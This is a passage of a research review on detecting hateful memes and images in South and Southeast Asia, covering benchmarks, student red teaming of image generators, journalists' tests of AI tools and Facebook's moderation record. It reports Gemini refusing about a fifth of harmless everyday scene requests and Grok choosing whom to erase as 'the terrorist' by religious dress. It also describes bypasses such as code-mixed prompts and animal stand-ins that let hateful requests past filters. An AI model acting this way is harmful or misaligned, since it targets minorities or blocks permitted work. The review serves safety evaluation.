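With examples added to the Bengali instructions, Gemini missed 50% of hateful memes instead of 70%, but it wrongly flagged 22% of harmless ones instead of 6%. Lowering Gemini's threshold for flagging memes would have had a similar effect. GPT-4o mini moved in the opposite direction and missed 74% of hateful memes instead of 50%. Wang and colleagues used the same pair of examples throughout, so a different pair might have given different results.

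### Understanding memes without the hate

A model may recognise hostility in general but miss it in a meme it does not understand. Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in *MemeCULT-1K*. They collected 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, Hindi and English about subjects such as cricket, exams and family life. People familiar with the culture wrote three explanations of each meme and a short note on its background. Thirteen models then explained each meme in one sentence, first without the note and then with it.

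A judge model scored nine of the thirteen models on a scale of 1 to 5, and human raters ranked the models in much the same order. The average score rose from 2.57 without the notes to 3.43 with them. Most models did worst in Bengali. GPT-5 Nano scored 3.04 on English memes and 1.98 on Bengali ones, though the notes raised its Bengali score to 3.64. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, scoring slightly higher in Bengali (3.84) than in English (3.70) without the notes.

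Dipto and colleagues sorted the mistakes of two models and found that few came from misreading the picture. Explanations that contradicted the picture made up at most 2.2% of the mistakes in any language. For the open model Gemma 12B, missing cultural knowledge caused 63% of the mistakes on Bengali memes, and the notes corrected only 22% of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often understood the type of reference but named the wrong person, place or event, especially in English and Hindi.

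The notes sometimes nearly gave away the answer, so the improvement overstates the effect of background knowledge alone. For example, the note on one cricket meme named two Bangladeshi players and said they made similar mistakes. The explanations the model had to match said almost the same thing.

Dipto and colleagues removed hateful and political memes, so their benchmark tests whether a model understands memes, which is a precondition for detecting hateful ones. A model that can't explain a joke about unsold cattle after Eid is unlikely to recognise a veiled reference to Logain. Even if it can explain the joke, it may not know about Logain, or it may understand the reference but fail to classify it as hateful.

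### Singapore and Nepal

Singaporean memes also use local slang and abbreviations. One meme in Cao and colleagues' collection describes "YPs" from two shopping malls meeting at a third. In Singapore slang, "YP" often means an ethnic Chinese gangster, and the malls stand for the districts around them. The caption stereotypes these districts as full of Chinese gangsters without naming an ethnic group.

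The researchers trained models on about 109,000 memes and tested them on 2,897 others from four Singaporean Instagram accounts. Qwen2-VL had an AUC of 0.64 before training and 0.82 with the best training method. With one standard method, most of the improvement came from training on memes from outside Singapore, which raised the AUC to 0.758. Adding Singaporean memes raised it to 0.772, and adding Wikipedia articles about Singapore raised it to 0.787.

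GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, labelled all the test memes, so the 0.82 measures agreement with GPT-4V rather than with Singaporeans. Cao and colleagues checked only about one in a thousand of the labels that GPT-4V produced without human guidance. If GPT-4V did not know a local insult, a trained model that recognised it would be marked wrong. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that local knowledge matters less than practice with memes.

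Results from an earlier contest also suggest caution. AI Singapore, a national research programme, invited teams to detect memes with social bias in English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *OSPC* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the entry that led the public leaderboard with an AUC of 0.775, compared with about 0.56 for two older models. The system turned each picture into a short written description, which sometimes left out who the people were. The team also used GPT-4V to label data and found it notably weaker in Tamil than in the other three languages.

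The Nepali results come from a shared task in which teams trained systems on the same 1,068 memes to label new ones as hateful or not. The definition covers hate based on ethnicity, religion and caste, but also gender, and the scores are not separated by target. *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (Khanal, 2026) trained a vision-language model that reads the words directly from the picture, and came second. *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026* (Wagle, Khanal and Adhikari, 2026) built several versions of a system to see what the words and the picture each contributed. *TeamHerald@CHIPSAL 2026* (Acharya, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) extracted the words and ignored the rest of the picture.

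| System | What it used | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Khanal | Whole meme, read by one model | 0.797 |
| Wagle and colleagues | Words and picture, processed separately and then combined | 0.683 |
| Acharya and colleagues | Words only | 0.655 |
| Wagle and colleagues | Words only | 0.646 |
| Wagle and colleagues | Picture only | 0.595 |
| Wagle and colleagues | Picture with the words blurred | 0.554 |

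Images alone were of little use. Wagle and colleagues argue that their image model, which was trained mainly on English web pages, could not interpret Nepali imagery and relied on clues such as how much text a meme contained. Adding the image to the text helped only when the system could relate the two. A version that simply joined the numerical representations of the image and text scored 0.614, worse than the text alone.

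Even the better combination had only a small advantage, in F1 score. The published accuracies correspond to 94 correct answers out of 134 test memes for the combined system and 97 for the words alone. The combined system has the higher F1 score because it performed more evenly on hateful and harmless memes. About two-thirds of the training memes are hateful, and the words-only system gained accuracy by labelling too many memes hateful. (Khanal describes harmless memes as the majority, but the other two teams' counts contradict this.) Hateful memes make up a much smaller share of ordinary traffic, so if a filter there wrongly flagged 27% of harmless memes, as the combined system did, most of the memes it flagged would be harmless.

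Khanal's lead over the combined system is less likely to be due to chance. It suggests that a newer model that can read Nepali script may do this task reasonably well after training on only about a thousand labelled memes. The remaining errors probably include coded hate. Wagle and colleagues attribute many of their system's misses to "cultural masking", in which implied political threats or words from mixed languages hide the hateful meaning. Many of that system's false alarms were political satire.

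### Whose label is correct

If Americans and Indians disagree about a third of memes, a filter's low score against Indian labels could reflect a difference of opinion rather than a failure to recognize hateful content. A platform with users in both countries can't match both sets of labels where they differ, and neither set is simply wrong.

This is a good objection to treating any one country's labels as the truth, but it applies to only some of the disagreement. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain why the labels differed. They gave sensitivity towards minorities or a difference in social norms as the reason in 53.6% of their explanations. One person said that a meme about someone with brown skin could mock a minority in the United States but not in India, where brown people are not a marginalised group. Annotators in both countries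 could fully understand that meme and still disagree about whether it was offensive.

Another 31% of the explanations concerned history and politics, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. In these cases, an annotator may have called a meme harmless because they did not know what it meant. For example, an American may see only vegetables in a cauliflower meme that an Indian recognises as a reference to a massacre. The American's label reflects a misunderstanding of the meme, not greater tolerance of massacres, and a model that gives the same label is also wrong about what the meme means.

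Lack of knowledge and disagreement about offence are not always easy to separate. One explanation in the historical group was that Cold War politics had made it more acceptable in the United States to call Chinese communism evil, and that reflects attitude as much as knowledge. Explaining the meme and asking for a second label would separate the two reasons better. People who change their label after reading about Logain lacked knowledge, and those who keep it disagree about offence. The same test would work on a model. Bui and colleagues gave their annotators no notes on the hateful memes, and none of the memes that Dipto and colleagues explained were hateful.

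A majority vote among a country's annotators can also hide disagreement within that country. Of the 66 Indian annotators in *Multi³Hate*, about 61% were Hindu and 21% Muslim. A random panel of five from this group would have no Muslim member about 29% of the time and a Muslim majority about 6% of the time. The "Indian" label on a meme about Muslims could therefore easily be the judgment of people the meme did not target. Publishing the labels by community as well as by country would show how often Hindu and Muslim annotators disagree, although 14 Muslim annotators are too few to represent Indian Muslims.

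## Benchmarks, red teaming and audits of image generators

Testers of image generators must first choose prompts, whereas meme researchers can collect pictures that people have already posted. The choice of prompts largely determines the result. Academic teams have written thousands of prompts based on documented hate symbols. Students in India have drawn on their own surroundings to search for failures. Journalists have taken hateful pictures from social media and asked popular tools to make similar ones.

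### A benchmark of ordinary-looking scenes

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 requests for pictures that look ordinary to most people but have a harmful meaning in one part of the world. The requests cover six regions and ten kinds of harm, including hate, religious offence and political provocation. Another 2,648 openly harmful requests serve as controls, such as one for a picture of a slur painted on a family's front door.

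Each cultural request starts from a documented symbol, gesture or practice. For South Asia, the sources include a survey of 98 untouchability practices in 1,589 villages, a report on caste and religious hate on Facebook in India, and court rulings on caste insults. A language model proposed entries from such sources. Two student researchers for each region, at least one of them a native speaker, then checked that each entry was harmful there and had at least two independent sources. They accepted 1,452 entries, and a language model turned each into about seven everyday scenes. One scene shows a village tea stall with a separate stack of cups, which in India can mean that Dalits may not drink from the same cups as other customers. A native speaker confirmed that each request in the final collection was harmful in its region.

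To measure how much local knowledge matters, Jang and colleagues had one judge model score every request seven times. Each score, from 0 to 10, indicated how strongly the described picture would exemplify a named kind of harm. For one score, they told the model that it had no particular cultural background. For the other six, they told it to act as an anthropologist of one of the regions and gave it a paragraph about that region's history, religion and coded references.

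| Requests | Judge for the request's region | Culture-blind judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 7.74 | 6.92 | +0.82 |
| Controls | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

The controls rule out one simple explanation for the gap, that a model playing an expert on harmful symbols gives everything a higher score. The researchers adapted the cultural requests from the same stock of openly harmful requests that supplied the controls, and the same model scored both sets on the same scale. For hate alone, the gap was +0.99 on cultural requests and −0.24 on controls. This is close to a matched comparison, although religion and politics have no controls.

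However, the controls are more obvious than the cultural requests, as well as needing no local knowledge. The regional judges were also told to look for hidden meanings, which could raise the scores of subtle scenes from anywhere. Jang and colleagues checked this on the East Asian requests by replacing the regional paragraph in the East Asian judge's instructions with the European one and leaving the rest unchanged. The average score fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 from a judge with no regional knowledge. The paragraph's content therefore matters, and the wrong regional knowledge can be worse than none. But in this experiment the right paragraph raised the score by only about 0.2 compared with no regional knowledge, whereas the increase for the same region in the main results was 0.95. The researchers did not repeat the experiment for South Asia.

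The gap also depends on how the task is worded. In a pilot with 120 requests, the researchers told all the judges to consider coded meanings and told the regional ones not to exaggerate. The gap was −0.10. When they removed both instructions, it rose to +0.59. They argue that the hint about coded meanings had shown the culture-blind judge what to look for. If so, adding a sentence about coded meanings to a filter's instructions might help it catch some of the hate it would otherwise miss.

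### The results for South and Southeast Asia

The benchmark's "South Asia" consists of India, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Jang and colleagues group Pakistan with the Middle East because of its religion, and their country list omits Myanmar and Sri Lanka. They give no separate figure for Southeast Asia, but they report a gap of +0.70 for India, the region's main country, and +0.74 for the other four countries together.

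| Region | All harms | Hate | Religion | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia, as defined above | +0.73 | +0.90 | +0.78 | +1.27 |
| Middle East, including Pakistan | +0.95 | +1.13 | +1.25 | +0.97 |
| East Asia | +0.95 | +0.50 | +1.46 | +2.18 |
| Europe | +0.55 | +0.81 | +0.32 | +1.14 |
| North America | +1.25 | +2.07 | +0.03 | +1.91 |
| South America | +0.63 | +0.47 | +0.60 | +1.27 |

The gap for hate in South Asia is close to Europe's and less than half of North America's, so these figures don't show that the model is especially poor at recognizing South Asian hate. Jang and colleagues point out that Europe's far-right symbols are widely documented, whereas many of the North American ones are obscure number codes. The model's performance may therefore depend more on how well known a symbol is than on whether it is Western.

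The model also seems to recognise the documented symbols of South Asia fairly well. The South Asian judge gave these requests an average score of 8.10, compared with 7.52 from the judges for the other five regions, the smallest difference for any region. But every entry needs two published sources, which favours symbols that are likely to appear in a model's training data. The cauliflower meme, for example, could not have qualified until journalists and monitors had written about it.

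The gap also isn't a miss rate, because the culture-blind judge still gave the South Asian requests an average of about 7.4 out of 10, which is far from harmless. The judge had been told which kind of harm to look for, and instructing a model to have no cultural background doesn't remove what it has learned. A real filter isn't told which harm to look for, so it could miss far more than these scores suggest.

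Jang and colleagues found a much larger difference in a small experiment with generated pictures. They made the pictures from 40 South Asian entries and asked judges from South Asia and other regions to rate how offensive the pictures were. For pictures made with the full method, the average rating was 7.50 from South Asian judges and 3.10 from the others. The judges rated offensiveness in general instead of a named kind of harm, which may explain the large difference. The experiment produced only 132 pictures, split between the full method and four simpler versions of it.

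### Whether a persona can stand in for local people

Using personas, Jang and colleagues obtained 93,499 scores in about three hours, which would have been impossible with human raters. People had already confirmed that the requests were harmful, so the persona judges were needed only to measure how much the score changed when the model received regional knowledge.

The method's weakness is that all seven judges are the same model. If a symbol is missing from both the model's training data and the regional paragraph, the regional judge and the culture-blind judge will both give it a low score, and the gap will be close to zero. The method therefore finds only the blind spots that a reminder can correct. The content of the paragraphs also contributes somewhat to the gap. The South Asian paragraph mentions "love jihad" and 969, among other things, and the region's gap fell from +0.73 to +0.64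 when the researchers removed every request related to a term or theme in it.

One persona also represents five countries, whose people often disagree about what is hateful. The human checks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the 26 native speakers who confirmed the requests, one was from India, four were from Bangladesh, three were from Indonesia and none were from Thailand or Vietnam. A single Indian reviewer can confirm that a symbol has a hateful meaning but can't show how Hindus, Muslims and Dalits would each judge it. Because the reviewers answered yes or no, it is unclear whether a persona's score of 8.10 is close to what local people would give.

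### How filters did on the same requests

Jang and colleagues sent a subset of the requests to five open image generators, each with one filter on the request and another on the finished picture. On average, 96.3% of cultural requests passed both filters, compared with about 88% of controls. They do not break the results down by region. Most of the openly harmful requests also got through, so these filters are weak in general. In a separate test on pictures made from all 13,357 requests, Stable Diffusion's picture filter, which mainly detects sexual content, let through 99.2% of pictures from cultural requests and 96.9% of those from controls.

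Llama Guard 4, Meta's safeguard model, did not fit the expected pattern. It blocked 54.4% of cultural requests and 50.5% of controls. For hate, its block rate was 16.5 percentage points higher for cultural requests than for controls. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the overall figures alone don't show cultural blindness, and rely instead on the result for religious offence, where Llama Guard 4 blocked only 37.1%. This is consistent with their explanation that the harm in these scenes lies entirely in a symbol, but there are no religious controls to compare it with.

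The benchmark also has no harmless requests; even the controls are harmful. Llama Guard 4 may have recognised the meaning of half the cultural scenes, or it may have reacted to surface details, such as a religious object or a crowd. Similar scenes without the hateful element would help distinguish these explanations. For the tea stall, that could be the same picture with all the cups on one shelf.

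### Filters also miss Western hate

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, provide a baseline for how filters do on Western hate, which helps in judging results on South Asian pictures. They used a language model to turn news captions into harmful requests and sent these to five open image generators with the external filters switched off. Their instructions for hate mention swastikas, burning crosses and antisemitic and racist tropes. Eight annotators, all of Greek background, rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, and each picture received at least four ratings.

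Requests for hateful pictures produced them 46.0% of the time. The rate was 70% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 62% for FLUX.1-dev and 28% for SDXL. A weak model may fail to produce a hateful picture because it draws the scene badly rather than because it refuses.

The researchers then ran three filters on the same pictures, about 16% of which the annotators had rated hateful.

| Filter | Hateful pictures missed | Flagged pictures that were hateful | AUC |
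|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 95.7% | 3.5% | 0.49 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 93.2% | 100% | 0.53 |
| Google ShieldGemma | 44.0% | 22.4% | 0.64 |

OpenAI's filter has no hate category for pictures, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted a picture as flagged if it scored high in any category, as they also did for ShieldGemma. The OpenAI result therefore mostly reflects the missing category. Rekognition does have labels for hate symbols. It was right every time it used them but missed more than nine in ten hateful pictures, probably because most did not contain a symbol on its short list. It misses most Western hate imagery, so the gap between regions could only be small.

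### Red teaming by students in Karnataka and Punjab

In red teaming, people test a system by trying to make it produce harmful output. Experts near AI companies' offices do much of this work, and their idea of harm can shape what they look for. For *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere worked with four universities away from the largest cities. Two were in India, one in Mangalore in the southern state of Karnataka and the other in Phagwara in the northern state of Punjab. The others were in Kano, Nigeria, and Cape Coast, Ghana.

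The students attended workshops on AI safety and then spent 12 weeks writing requests, supervised by lecturers. The organisers encouraged requests that looked harmless, drew on local life and used whatever languages the students preferred. For each request, a student saw 12 pictures from a mix of seven image generators and submitted any that seemed harmful, with an explanation. The 524 identified participants submitted 26,139 pairs of requests and pictures, of which 14,422 came from India. Some students found the work distressing. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

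Students in both Indian cities submitted a relatively high share of pictures that they said targeted people's religion. They could describe a harm in their own words when it fitted none of the form's categories, and Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to group these comments, then read the groups themselves. Many of the pictures broke religious rules, for example by showing forbidden food beside a holy book or a Hindu god, or a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Others showed bad omens or one god in place of another. The generators also associated Kashmiris and Pakistani men with violence.

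The standard categories for unsafe pictures, such as violence, sexual content and hate symbols, leave most of this out, but much of it isn't communal hate either. One student objected to a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, which another viewer might see as a sign of friendship. Drawing the wrong god is a factual error, and blocking the picture would not teach the generator to draw the right one. The pictures with forbidden food are closer to hate, because given the violence over beef in India, a picture of a Muslim with beef in front of a Hindu god could be a serious provocation.

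Other harms are visible only across many pictures. When students asked for "a religious Indian", they got only pictures of Hindus. Each picture is harmless on its own, so a filter's check of one picture at a time would give no reason to block any of them.

Rastogi and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2 on the submitted pictures with its default policies. It rated 55.5% of all the pictures safe, and 55.9% of those that students had labelled as hate symbols, hate groups or harassment. ShieldGemma 2 has no default policy on hate, so it must have flagged the other 44% of these for another reason, such as violence. It does have a default policy on sexually explicit content, but it flagged only 14.5% of the pictures that students called sexually explicit. Either the filter missed many of these pictures or the students used the term broadly, and it is hard to tell which without a test on harmless pictures.

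Many requests mixed English with a local language. Rastogi and colleagues compared these with English translations and report that mixing languages let requests past two text filters. The original ShieldGemma passed the mixed versions of 39% of the requests it flagged in English, and Perspective API passed 25%. But nearly as many requests passed in English and were flagged in the mixed version. One harmless request about a man holding a rope was flagged only when the word for rope was in Hausa, a Nigerian language. Mixing languages therefore made the filters' decisions less consistent but barely changed how much they blocked. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of all requests in English and 4.9% in the mixed versions, and Perspective API flagged 20.9% and 20.6%.

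The project can show that a kind of harm exists but not how common it is, because students were looking for failures and the data contains only the pictures they submitted. All the participants were university students, the training materials were in English, and there was no site in Southeast Asia. The generators were also old, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, so a current model might draw many of the gods and dishes correctly.

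The local approach changed what people tested. An estimated 57% of participants in an earlier online contest with the same format came from North America, and only 83 of the contest's requests also appear in the new collection. Surprisingly, a larger share of the contest's requests mentioned something specific to a culture (74%, compared with 58% in the new collection). Many of the contest's cultural references were to art, while the students wrote more about food, ritual and relations between social groups.

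### BOOM's test of five tools

In October 2024, BOOM published a test that was much smaller but closer to the hate imagery that people were sharing. Besides the "rail jihad" pictures, its journalists had found AI-generated pictures on social media that showed Muslims abusing children and collecting stones to attack a Hindu procession. Many had Meta AI's watermark. The journalists used a vision model to work out what request could have produced each picture. They also wrote a version that named the religions involved and two one-line versions that stated the accusation directly. They sent the requests to several free tools.

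The article lists four tested tools (Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and Adobe Firefly) but also gives a rate for ChatGPT. It reports 240 requests in total, which would be 48 per tool if five tools were tested equally. All five published percentages match a whole number out of 48.

| Tool | Requests accepted | Number out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 92% | 44 |
| Adobe Firefly | 92% | 44 |
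| ChatGPT | 90% | 43 |
| Copilot | 71% | 34 |
| Gemini | 4% | 2 |

A figure of 71% would be impossible if four tools each received 60 requests. Four versions of each request would also mean that the test used only 12 pictures, which fits BOOM's statement that 58.3% (seven out of 12) had Meta's watermark. This reconstruction could be wrong, but it suggests that the percentages are based on few examples.

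Even so, chance can't explain the difference between Gemini and the others. Copilot's lower rate is less certain. BOOM notes that Copilot and ChatGPT both used the same OpenAI image generator, DALL-E, so if the difference between them is real, it probably came from the filters or settings around the generator.

BOOM did not test comparable accusations against a Western minority, so the rates can't show that the tools were more permissive about India. It also didn't send harmless requests about Muslims, so a refusal doesn't show that a tool recognised the accusation. This matters most for Gemini, because Google had paused its generation of pictures of people in February 2024 after a controversy over historical images. BOOM suggests that the pause, which would have blocked harmless pictures of people too, may explain Gemini's 4%.

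Meta replied that it had reviewed the pictures BOOM sent and found that they did not violate its policies.

### Newer generators

All five tools have changed since 2024, so BOOM's rates describe earlier versions. The closest thing to a retest is *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), though its scenes are not from South Asia. *AnimalFarm* took 35 hateful scenes about Asian, Black, Jewish and Muslim people from an internet forum and described them with cats, pigs or other characters in place of the people. It also asked generators to edit existing racist pictures in the same way. People labelled all the results and counted a picture as hateful only if it contained recognisable hateful cues.

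Across all the tasks, 88.3% of requests produced a hateful picture. Text-only requests produced one 97.2% of the time with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and 66.6% of the time with OpenAI's GPT Image 2. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for the other third, and every picture it returned was hateful. It returned a picture for 77.3% of requests in Chinese and 55.8% in English, so at least one current model still blocks more requests in English. The other generators showed almost no difference between the two languages.

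The tests that gave Gemini 4% and 97.2% used different requests, so the change does not mean that Google removed a working hate filter. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the change. It asked several generators for harmless everyday scenes without specifying details such as a person's race or religion. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash image model, also called Nano Banana 2, returned nothing for 21.2% of these requests, mostly on topics connected with race, religion and profession. GPT Image 2 returned nothing for 0.3%.

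Gemini 3.1 Flash refused about a fifth of ordinary requests but only 2.4% of requests for hateful scenes with animals. Its refusals seem to depend more on whether a topic is sensitive than on whether the request is hostile. A cartoon animal may therefore not trigger a refusal even when the scene is plainly racist. This is worrying for India, where hateful pictures include snakes in skullcaps.

Chu and colleagues also tested whether filters could detect 4,370 of the hateful pictures. The best model, GPT-5.5, missed 26.1%, Gemini 3.1 Flash missed 32.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 57.5%. The researchers dropped two commercial moderation services after neither flagged any of 30 hateful pictures in a first check. Those pictures still showed people, who had not yet been replaced with animals.

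### Grok and the "terrorist"

In January 2026, for *Grok's 'Terrorist' Test* (Rizwan, 2026), BOOM's journalists gave pictures to Grok, the AI assistant on X, and asked it to remove "the terrorist". One picture showed two women, each holding a child and a gun. Grok removed the one in a burqa and left the one in jeans. In a picture of two men on a train, it removed the man with a beard and skullcap and left the man in saffron robes. When asked to remove a "terrorist sympathiser" from a picture of Narendra Modi and the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, it removed Gandhi.

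Rizwan gives examples without a sample size or a rate, so they don't show how often Grok behaved this way. The picture of the two armed women is still good evidence, because both had guns and the most obvious difference between them was their clothes. Repeating the edit many times, with the women's positions swapped, would show whether the choice was consistent.

Filters would have difficulty detecting this because the request names no religious group and the finished picture shows a woman with a child and a gun, with no sign that anyone is missing. The hostility appears only in the choice of whom to remove, so a filter would have to compare the original picture with the edited one. Refusing the request would be simpler, since nobody can identify a terrorist by appearance. Salvatore Romano of the research group AI Forensics told Rizwan that Grok seemed designed to avoid certain kinds of restriction.

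### Failing to recognise hate or allowing it

A generator can produce a communal picture because its filter does not recognise the hate or because the company's rules allow the picture. Training the filter on more "rail jihad" pictures would not help if the company considers them acceptable.

Chu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that detectors fail to recognize hateful content. They gave most of their detectors the human annotators' written definition of hateful content, so a narrow company policy can't explain why those detectors missed it. One detector without such a definition scored a hateful scene with a person at 0.734 but scored a matching scene with a cat at 0.342 and classified it as harmless. Jang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, because their regional judges gave higher scores on the same scale once they had the relevant knowledge.

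BOOM's results look more like the effect of permissive rules than of failed detection. Its one-line requests named Muslims and stated what they were supposedly doing, so a filter did not need to decode anything. Many of the pictures were fear speech, which a policy written around insults would let through. Meta's reply is the strongest evidence, because the company reached its decision after a review. That decision is hard to reconcile with Meta's own definition of hate, which covers negative stereotypes. The other companies' reasons are unknown, and a filter could also have failed to recognise an accusation that a policy forbade.

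Some failures lie between the two. OpenAI left hate out of the default categories its moderation filter checks in pictures, and Google did the same with ShieldGemma 2. These were decisions about what the filters cover, and either company may still consider hateful pictures unacceptable.

In all three approaches, hateful or demeaning pictures of the region's communities got past filters, but the pictures differed in how much local knowledge a filter would need to stop them. Jang and colleagues deliberately chose scenes that outsiders would misread. Students in India found some harms of that kind and others, such as Kashmiris shown as violent, that an outsider could understand. A filter would need little local knowledge to stop BOOM's one-line requests. A company that tested only coded symbols could conclude that it mainly needed regional expertise, even though its filter also let through open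 accusations.

None of these studies measured whether filters miss more hate imagery from some regions than from others. That would require comparing matched accusations against, for example, Muslims in India and Jews in Europe. Testers could find out whether a filter failed to recognize what a picture meant or had rules that allowed it by using the method suggested earlier for memes, explaining each picture that got through and asking the filter for a second decision.

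## Platform moderation: test adverts and hate images in circulation

Once someone posts a hateful picture, the platform's filters and reviewers determine whether it stays up. Most of the evidence about how well they work in South and Southeast Asia concerns Facebook and its owner, Meta, because of Facebook's part in earlier violence there.

### Myanmar, Sri Lanka and India

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters that social media had "substantively contributed to the level of acrimony and dissension and conflict" there. He added that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook, according to the Associated Press' *‘Kill more’* (2022).

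Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR concluded that before 2018 the company had done too little to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, accepted this conclusion on Facebook's behalf. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne".

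Facebook went from two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015 to 99 by the end of 2018, and it also improved its automatic detection. Warofka reports that in the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 hateful items in Myanmar and had found 63% of them itself, up from 13% in late 2017. The 63% is a share of the items Facebook acted on, not of all hateful items, so it leaves out hate that nobody found. If another 64,000 hateful items had gone unnoticed, the figure would still have been 63%, but Facebook itself would have found only about 32% of the total.

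In Sri Lanka, anti-Muslim riots in early 2018 killed at least three people. Facebook also commissioned *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018), by the human rights consultancy Article One. It found that hate speech and rumours on the platform, including one about sterilisation pills in restaurant food, may have contributed to the violence. Article One criticised Facebook's slow response and limited knowledge of local languages and culture. Most of the civil society groups it interviewed said they had tried to alert the company to misuse, some as early as 2009.

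By September 2018, Facebook had added 57 moderators for Sri Lanka and improved its detection of hate in Sinhala. In 2020, it apologised for its role in the 2018 unrest there (The Jakarta Post, *Facebook apologizes for role in 2018 Sri Lanka unrest*, 2020).

The main internal evidence on India comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. They showed that Facebook knew users in India were seeing large amounts of anti-Muslim propaganda. In one document, staff wrote that the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, so much of this content was never flagged. Without a classifier, a hateful post in Bengali would normally reach a reviewer only if a user reported it.

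### More languages, fewer removals

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says its new AI systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It says the systems also understand regional code words, emoji and slang, which a filter needs to detect coded hate. But the early results it published concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and include none for hate.

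Meta has been removing far less hateful content while expanding its language coverage. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes", under which automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and the most serious violations. Human Rights Myanmar compared Meta's global figures for Facebook before and after the change. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

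| Hateful conduct on Facebook, worldwide | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items deleted | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share Facebook found itself | 95% | 66–74% |
| Items Facebook found itself | About 11.6 million | About 1.65–1.85 million |
| Items deleted after user reports | About 0.6 million | About 0.65–0.85 million |

The fall is entirely in posts that Facebook itself found. This puts more of the burden on users, who have to see a hateful post and recognise it before they can report it.

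Fewer deletions would be an improvement if most of those Meta stopped making had been mistakes. Meta's answer to critics is that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Prevalence is Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. It is a global average, so it could easily hide a rise in one country. If a country accounted for 1% of the world's views of hateful content and its views of such content doubled, the global figure would rise by only 1%, for example from 0.0200% to 0.0202% of all views.

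Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, meaning roughly nine in 100 enforcement actions were wrong. That figure covers all kinds of violation and only content that Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure how much hate stayed up. Meta reports its enforcement data by type of violation, not by country or language, so readers can't tell whether the Bengali classifier gap described in the leaked documents has closed.

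The figures Meta publishes by country count items restricted under local law. In the first half of 2026, it restricted 5.44 million items in India, 131 times as many as before, and 20.6 million in Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) defines these as items that break local law but not Meta's own rules, so they should not include posts that Meta considers hateful. Zahra H's *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* attributes India's increase to stricter rules and automated compliance. The Indian figure alone is more than double the number of items Facebook deleted worldwide for hateful conduct in the previous half-year, so Meta can clearly act on a very large scale in the region when a law requires it.

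### Eight adverts in Burmese

Facebook reviews adverts before they appear, so a researcher can submit a hateful advert with a future publication date, wait for the decision and delete the advert before anyone sees it.

In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight examples of hate speech against the Rohingya to Facebook as test adverts. Progressive Voice's *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022) reproduces the group's account. The examples came from the UN mission's report. Some called for killing, some compared the Rohingya to animals and others demanded their exclusion. Facebook approved all eight, although they broke its published rules.

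Global Witness acknowledged that eight adverts is a small sample. A filter that approved 69% of such adverts would approve eight in a row about one time in 20, so the approval of all eight is good evidence that Facebook would have approved most adverts of this kind, though not necessarily nearly all. The failure is also hard to excuse, because the adverts used little coded language. The UN had already published the examples, and several came from old Facebook posts, so even a list of known hateful sentences might have caught some of them.

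Global Witness submitted each advert as an image. To reject it, an automated filter would have had to read the Burmese words in the picture and then classify them as hateful. A failure at either step would have let the advert through. Submitting the same sentences as ordinary text would have shown which step failed.

Meta told the Associated Press that it had built a team of Burmese speakers, banned the military from its platforms and invested in Burmese-language technology. These measures do not explain why Facebook approved the eight test adverts. Global Witness later found that Facebook also failed to detect clear hate speech in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, so the problem extended beyond Asia.

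### Twenty-two adverts during India's election

Ekō, a group that campaigns on corporate accountability, ran a larger test with India Civil Watch International in May 2024, during India's national election. *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated* describes 22 adverts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. Each combined text with a picture made by a popular image generator. The pictures showed scenes such as a burning place of worship or a crowd of migrants at the border.

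Meta approved 14 of the adverts within 24 hours. It rejected five for hate speech or incitement and three because they might count as political adverts, which only authorised accounts may run. Those three rejections don't show that Meta recognised anything hateful, since an advert for a clean-water campaign could fail the same check. Excluding them, Meta missed 14 of 19 adverts, or 74%. With so few adverts, the true miss rate for similar material could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

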